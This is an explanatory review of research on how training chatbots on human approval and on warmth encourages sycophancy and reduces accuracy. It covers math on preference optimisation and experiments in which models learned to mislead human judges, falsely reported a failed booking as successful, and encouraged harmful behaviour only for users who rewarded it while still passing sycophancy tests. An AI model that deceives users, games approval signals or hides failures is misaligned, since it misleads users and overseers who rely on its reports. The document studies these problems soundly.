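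OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. To check them, it has developed test questions for each part of the document and uses a model to grade the answers. OpenAI says at least one researcher reviewed each question. Such tests can reveal a gap between policy and behaviour, but they affect what users get only if a bad result can delay a launch. Product teams can also have their own targets, such as the 5% rise in daily active users in the October 2025 memo.

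Developers also differ in what they measure and emphasise. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules. Google competes for users' approval on LM Arena, where its Gemini 3 model overtook OpenAI's in November 2025. However, a high ranking there doesn't show how much weight Google gives such comparisons in training.

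Elon Musk pushed for a much more direct measure of engagement at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, cites two people who said that Musk had repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings, a metric of how long people spend conversing with the chatbot. An answer that settles a question in ten seconds scores lower on this metric than one that keeps the user talking for ten minutes.

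## How training on human approval rewards agreement

Raters in preference training don't have to explain their choices. If a rater picks a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken claim about foreign aid, the training data record only the choice, not whether the rater believed the claim or just liked the friendlier tone.

### From choices to rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard method. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer to a question has a hidden score, called its reward. The gap between two rewards determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

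P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, and exp(z) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. Turned around, the formula gives the gap in rewards from the raters' choices:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. The agreeing reply's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

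Nobody can observe a reward directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. For each recorded choice, the training software calculates a loss and adjusts the reward model to make it smaller:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The loss is large when the reward model gave the chosen answer a low probability. If raters split 60–40, the average loss is smallest when the gap is 0.405, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly therefore also reproduces their bias.

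Developers then train the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the chatbot in training gives to each possible answer, and π₀ for those of the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because a chatbot trained without the penalty may give the same high-scoring answer every time.

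The ideal solution has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of answer y is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the formula for the agreeing answer by the formula for the correction removes Z and leaves:

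new odds of agreement = 0.25 × 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1 the odds are 0.375, so the trained model agrees 27% of the time. At β = 0.1 the bias of 1.5 to 1 is raised to the tenth power, which brings the odds to 14.4, and the model agrees about 94% of the time. The table also shows the case where 60% of raters prefer the correction instead.

| β | Agreement after training if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Agreement after training if 60% prefer correction |
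|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training magnifies a slight preference for the truth as strongly as a slight preference for agreement, so much depends on whether raters choose the truthful answer over the agreeable one more or less than half the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. The effect is weaker when the starting model gives the correct answer a high probability. If it agreed 1% of the time, training would raise this to 1.5% at β = 1, but to 37% at β = 0.1.

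Real corrections vary in quality, which can reverse the outcome. Suppose nine in ten corrections are curt, and raters prefer agreement to them 60% of the time. The tenth explains the matter so well that raters prefer it to agreement 98% of the time. Training at β = 1 would then cut agreement from 20% to about 4%, because the chatbot would learn to give the excellent correction.

### What raters and reward models prefer

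Human raters reward agreement, though not by much. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers for Anthropic had chosen between two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The paper then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

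The researchers also tested 266 misconceptions on the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a convincing agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and kept the one that scored best. The crowdworkers also could not look anything up. These results suggest that a chatbot that only contradicts the user will lose approval, while one that explains why the user is wrong may keep it.

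Reinforcement learning increased Claude 2's tendency to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the reward model from that training picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations probably contributed.

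Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a rater who prefers agreement with a correct user is rewarding accuracy. To separate the two cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used a language model to grade how far each answer in three sets of human choices agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

| Source of the choices | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
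|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest when the user was right, but it sometimes persisted when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena) favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This difference matters because OpenAI has used its position on Chatbot Arena as a measure of success.

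Reward models that anyone can download show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. The researchers also generated new answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

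### When raters cannot check

Raters can reward accuracy only when they can recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more money for correct judgements, so they had a reason to be careful.

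| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, choices on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 pp | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 pp | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or quoting only passages that supported them. Their wrong programs passed the judges' simple tests and were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

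These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not judge whether answers were correct, and the chatbot could not learn to give correct ones.

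Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment that used Chatbot Arena choices, but gave both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Preference training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text seems to explain most of the gain. They did not repeat the study with human judges, or retrain models on the other two tasks.

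The corrected experiment is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more accurate, even when the reward model is built from ordinary people's choices. The original experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model has no access to the facts. Many users also lack the facts when they rate an answer about foreign aid, because they don't have the budget figures in front of them.

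### When the rater is the user

A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, unlike a paid rater. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on these clicks makes the bias worse, because the user who asked about foreign aid is more likely than a paid rater to hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it would help to explain why OpenAI's attempt to train on clicks in April 2025 went wrong.

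*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which one language model played users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was repeatedly trained on that feedback. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking system failed without the user seeing the error. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When users revealed their opinions while asking political questions, it learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

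The model also learned to treat users differently. In therapy-like conversations, the researchers had only 2% of users give positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behavior. After training, the model encouraged these users and continued to behave properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. By the same process, a chatbot could learn to confirm a false belief only for people who would reward it for doing so, and a company that checked the chatbot's average accuracy might never notice.

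Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' tastes, so the experiment cannot show how often real people reward such behaviour. They got similar results with several other small models. Still, the booking scenario could occur with ordinary users who can't see what the chatbot has done.

### Length, layout and confident guesses

The mathematics applies to anything raters like, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose raters choose the version with bullet points 55% of the time when two versions of an answer contain the same facts. The extra reward for bullet points is only 0.2, but if the starting model used them in 30% of its answers, training at β = 0.1 would raise this to about 76%. The CNTI interviews suggested that some users would welcome the change, but a layout that looks well organised can also lead raters to approve of an answer more than its facts justify.

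Training on human approval can also reward length. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers because they were long or sounded assertive. They also describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) that used upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as a reward. The trained model wrote longer, lower-quality answers. Raters have some reason to like long answers, which can contain more useful information, but a reward model may learn to score the length itself.

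Confidence is harder to judge because a confident answer is often right. A rater who can't check the facts may prefer a definite answer to an uncertain one, as the interviewee who asked about Jerome Powell did. Tests can create the same incentive even when no human preference is involved. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 10% sure scores better on average by guessing.

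Developers can remove the incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model must be more than 75% sure, because at 75% the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3. This method requires someone to know the right answer, so it works better for a question about the size of the aid budget than for one about whether aid works.

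### Rewarding changes of mind

Human reactions other than approval, such as a change of mind, can also serve as a reward. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

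The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. For each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two open models with an average effect of 7.3 points, but only about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for leading commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training differed by 3.5 points, so a company's ordinary training can change persuasiveness more than the researchers' deliberate attempt to increase it did.

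Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the model to provide information made it more persuasive than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and moral arguments. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained about half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models. But after checking 466,769 claims, the researchers found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) similarly reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

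This can happen even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, because a model under pressure to produce many claims may run out of ones it can support. These chatbots were arguing for an assigned position, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adopts the user's. The experiment is still relevant to engagement pressure because it shows that accuracy can fall when the reward measures people's reactions but not truth.

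### What reduces the bias

Rewarding accuracy directly has the clearest support. Wen and colleagues' models improved when they were rewarded for actually being correct, and OpenAI reported a large fall in sycophancy after it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect reward model could help by telling a model to respond sycophantically to the hardest misconceptions in their study and generating 4,096 answers to each. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best answer to each misconception, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always preferred a truthful answer, about 25% were sycophantic, because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

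*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also describes a simple way to reduce sycophancy. The researchers inserted a user request for truthful responses before the Claude 2 reward model scored each answer, and the answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model evidently contained information about truth that its normal scores did not fully use.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the foreign aid example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at its original 20%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several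 answers. To apply either penalty, developers need to reliably detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a chatbot might learn to imply agreement in ways their detector misses.

Choosing different raters may also help. The Community Alignment raters hardly favoured agreement, though their instructions and the answers they compared also differed from those in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not show that a chatbot trained on the Community Alignment ratings would agree with users less than one trained on the others.

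Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily stop training from rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on an opposite set that played down the same quality. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on the original instructions and 36.9% when trained on the opposite ones. The difference is small, especially since the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to cause trouble. Among 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

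Williams and colleagues had less success using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

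### How sycophantic current models are

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants' accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure. Newer models do much better on tests this simple. In *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning, recent small and mid-sized models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method.

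Harder tests still find large differences between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some older ones. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the messages were written to provoke agreement, these figures do not measure how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary conversations.

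*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether 17 models would reverse a position they had taken. Gemini-3-Flash did so on 5.3% of topics and Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 55.7%. Models with higher LM Arena scores, which are based on users' choices, reversed themselves less often. However, the models users prefer are usually also more capable, and their knowledge may outweigh any tendency to agree that comes from users' approval.

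Progress over time is less clear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more considerations supporting their position than opposing it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. These papers define sycophancy differently, and a model that no longer abandons a correct figure may still give arguments that favor the user's position.

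Tests that count changed answers also need a control, because a model may change its answer without any pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and pairs each test conversation with one that differs only in what the user says. Suppose a model abandons the correct foreign aid figure in 12% of conversations where the user objects, and in 10% where the user makes a neutral remark. The objection would then account for only 2 percentage points, and the other 10 would be ordinary inconsistency.

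## What making a model warmer does to its accuracy

Training on human approval can make a chatbot both friendlier and more agreeable, so comparing a friendly chatbot with a blunt one can't show whether the friendly tone causes mistakes. To test that, a researcher has to change one model's tone and leave everything else alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried to do this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which appeared in the journal Nature in April 2026.

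### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. The sample was spread evenly over factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and everything else, and contained 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions. They were to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings.

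The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The models became warmer according to an automatic score, which measures how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

Each model answered four sets of questions in ordinary prose. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. Disinfo covers 125 conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The researchers used 500 questions from each of the other three sets.

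In some versions, the user also mentioned their mood, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time. It accepted an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so a vague reply that eventually mentioned the truth could pass.

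### How much accuracy fell

On plain questions, the warm models had higher error rates on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

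These averages hide large differences between models. The table, based on the detailed results in the 2025 version, shows the increase in each warm model's error rate in percentage points.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User with a false belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
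| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

On plain questions, three of the five models lost less than 5 points of accuracy, and Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b accounted for most of the average drop. When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions grew much wider for Qwen-32b and the two Llama models but narrowed for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the only one of the five that had been ChatGPT's default model, was never more than about 8 points worse in any condition.

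### Why the headlines give bigger numbers

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise was 7.43 points. Across the 90 combinations of model and condition, the rise ranged from 0.25 to 27.5 points, so the abstract's range fits the larger increases. Only about a third of the combinations reached 10 points, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b.

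In the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) also changed the unit from percentage points to percentages. They wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The University of Oxford's news item about the same paper, which has the same title as the press release, kept the percentage points.

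A 30% drop in accuracy, a 30% increase in mistakes, and a 30-percentage-point rise in the error rate are three different changes. For a chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right, the first would lower its score to 56, the second to 74, and the third to 50.

Averaged over the five models, accuracy on plain questions fell from about 81% to 75%. In relative terms, the warm models were about 8% less accurate and made about 36% more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues report a 60% relative increase in mistakes because they averaged the increases on the four question sets, and the sets with few errors to begin with had the largest relative increases. The press release therefore overstates the typical loss of accuracy and understates the typical rise in mistakes.

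Warm models were also "about 40% more likely" to affirm a false belief, which also seems to be a relative figure. When users stated a false belief, the original models answered incorrectly about 24% of the time and the warm ones about 35%.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before, although GPT-4o lost 2 points on MMLU. The fifth, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points. Warmth training is therefore unlikely to have erased much knowledge from the larger models, which seem to have kept the facts but used them less reliably in conversation.

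The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, which suggests that fine-tuning had not weakened their safety training. Fine-tuning can have that effect, and it could be enough to make a model promote conspiracy theories.

Refusals also caused a smaller problem with the main results. The researchers left refused questions out of the error rates, except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. On MedQA, the original Llama models refused about 5% of the time and the warm versions less than 0.5%. If the originals refused mostly hard questions, leaving those questions out made the originals look more accurate. This can't explain much of the overall result, since the other three models seldom refused MedQA questions in either version.

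Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, with 0.32 points fewer errors for every extra 100 characters. Adjusting for length lowered the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points. However, the adjustment covers only total length. Warm answers use some of their words for comfort, which leaves fewer for facts, and the lenient marking favored answers with more facts.

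For the most informative control, which they call cold fine-tuning, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that training on these conversations does not by itself make the three models less accurate.

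Cold fine-tuning also helps test whether the warm models became less accurate because GPT-4o introduced factual errors when it rewrote the answers. The researchers compared 50 of the warm answers with the originals to check that the content had stayed the same. But if GPT-4o had changed the facts in 2% of its rewrites, a random sample of 50 would have had a 36% chance of including none of them. The researchers made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold answers should contain most of the same errors. Since the cold models did not get worse, such errors probably explain little of the warm models' loss of accuracy.

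Even so, the cold answers were more direct as well as less warm, and directness could help a model give a clear answer. The researchers also did not train cold versions of Llama-8b or of Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried making models warm through written instructions (a system prompt) instead of fine-tuning. Errors rose by less, and less consistently, than with fine-tuning. In the 2025 version, Qwen-32b became less accurate in every condition, by up to 12 points. Llama-70b did as well as before or better in 15 of 18 conditions. Its accuracy fell only when the user stated a false belief and was also angry, sad or under pressure. A warm tone can therefore reduce accuracy without fine-tuning, but it does not always do so.

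### Whether the training data are to blame

The experiment lacks an obvious comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with the original answers unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three, in percentage points.

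| Question set | Trained on the original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original answers reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations on many topics, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions. The reasoning model also lost accuracy on TriviaQA, by 14 points with the original answers and 5 with the warm ones.

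This is a serious objection, but it does not overturn the Nature result. If the conversations had reduced accuracy, cold fine-tuning should have reduced it too, and it did not. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues trained only small models. They also used almost ten times as many conversations and tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that only their smallest model lost general knowledge. The objection is therefore strongest for small models and for Mistral-Small, which had no cold version.

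Shi and colleagues also could not have detected much extra sycophancy, because the three models already chose the agreeable answer about 94–96% of the time on their sycophancy test before any training.

Running the experiment on large models with all three kinds of answer (original, warm and cold) would settle most of this disagreement. For now, the cold models are good evidence that tone matters for the larger models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

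### Why warmth might lead to errors

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting others. A model trained on human text would learn to associate warm wording with this kind of accommodation, so training it to sound warmer would also make it somewhat more accommodating. The other is that raters in preference training reward warmth even when the answer is wrong. Both may be true, since raters' preferences could strengthen an association the model had already learned from text.

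Both explanations fit the larger gap when users state a false belief, but neither easily explains why warm models do worse on plain trivia, where the user has stated no belief to contradict. One warm answer from GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, then added that the United States played a significant role in it. This mistake doesn't flatter anyone and looks more like careless writing, which may also be more common in casual, chatty text.

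Some warm answers better fit the idea that the model is avoiding contradiction. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), an Oxford Internet Institute web page about the research, includes a warm model's reply on whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The model called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", while most models call the claim a hoax.

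Experiments with invented characters give the first explanation some support. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to 4,950 opinions that ended with questions such as "Don't you agree?" Unsurprisingly, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often in nine of the models, which had evidently learned this pattern from how agreeable people behave. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

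But in most of the models, playing a character reduced agreement overall. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time with no character and 5% on average with one. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the more agreeable characters agreed slightly less often. The prompts also asked about opinions, so agreement was not necessarily an error.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the link between warmth and accuracy inside a model. They worked mostly with Llama 2 7B, an old, small model. As a model processes text, it represents traits such as warmth partly as directions in its internal numbers. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting those numbers along its direction. The table shows how strongly each trait appeared, scored out of 100.

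| Change to the model | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by the usual method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing the model's sycophancy also removed more than half of its warmth, but making it warmer did not make it more sycophantic. The second result is only weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because sycophancy was already high and warmth rose by only 4.5 points. Separating the directions for warmth and sycophancy restored some, but not all, of the lost warmth. The two traits overlap only partly, at least in this model.

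None of this shows how much raters' preferences contribute to the loss of accuracy. A researcher could test this by giving the same warmth training to two versions of a model, one from before preference training and one from after. If only the later version became less accurate, raters' preferences would be the likelier cause.

The effect of sadness is also less clear than the Nature paper suggests. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions and put them to six versions of Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Every version became more honest on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, but five of the six got worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama's medical score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering the question. An emotional message can therefore lower accuracy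 even when the model isn't sparing the user's feelings.

### Whether the result applies to real products

Large companies make chatbots friendly by combining many training signals, some of which reward correct answers, rather than only fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten answers. A company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid most of the loss in accuracy, or its tests might miss the loss, since the warm models in the Nature experiment still did well on standard benchmarks. Ibrahim and colleagues expect their method to resemble what smaller developers of companion and counselling apps do, which seems plausible.

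The five models also date from 2024. Newer ones know more and often reason before answering. This might help them notice that a kind reply is false, or it might help them think of reasons to agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned reasoning off in all 14 models they tested for sycophancy, so their results can't show which happens. The small DeepSeek-R1 model is a poor substitute for the reasoning models that most people use.

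Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare. If 2% of factual questions came from users who mention being sad, the extra 4.5 points of error for those users would add less than 0.1 points to the overall error rate. The extra error would still matter to those users, especially if they asked about medicine. The loss of accuracy on plain questions would affect many more people, and Shi and colleagues dispute that finding most directly.

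Anthropic has described a similar conflict in its own models. In a post on user wellbeing, it reported a test in which new Claude models continued old conversations where an earlier model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributed the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

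This is Anthropic's interpretation rather than an experimental result, since the three models differ in many ways. The percentages are also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select conversations that needed correcting. In new conversations, all three models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 could therefore push back less insistently than Haiku 4.5 and still be much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1.

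### Making a model both warm and accurate

Warmth training barely reduced factual accuracy when Shi and colleagues chose training data that resembled the tests. They trained the same three small models on 4,803 warm answers to questions from sources such as mathematics and medical datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on TriviaQA and 0.7 on TruthfulQA, and did not change on MedQA. This shows that a model can learn a warm tone without losing much accuracy, at least when its training includes plenty of material like the questions it will be asked.

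The same models scored lower on the test of honesty under pressure, by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek-R1 and 9 for Qwen3. The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen3's drop may be due to chance. The pattern still fits the Nature paper's account, in which warm models can give the correct answer but are more likely to abandon it.

Matching the tone to the task helped. In a second version of the training data, answers were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user was mistaken and warm for emotional support. With this data, honesty fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek-R1 but rose by 20 for Qwen3. Reinforcement learning for empathy alone worked less well, lowering both honesty and factual recall in a single trial with another small model.

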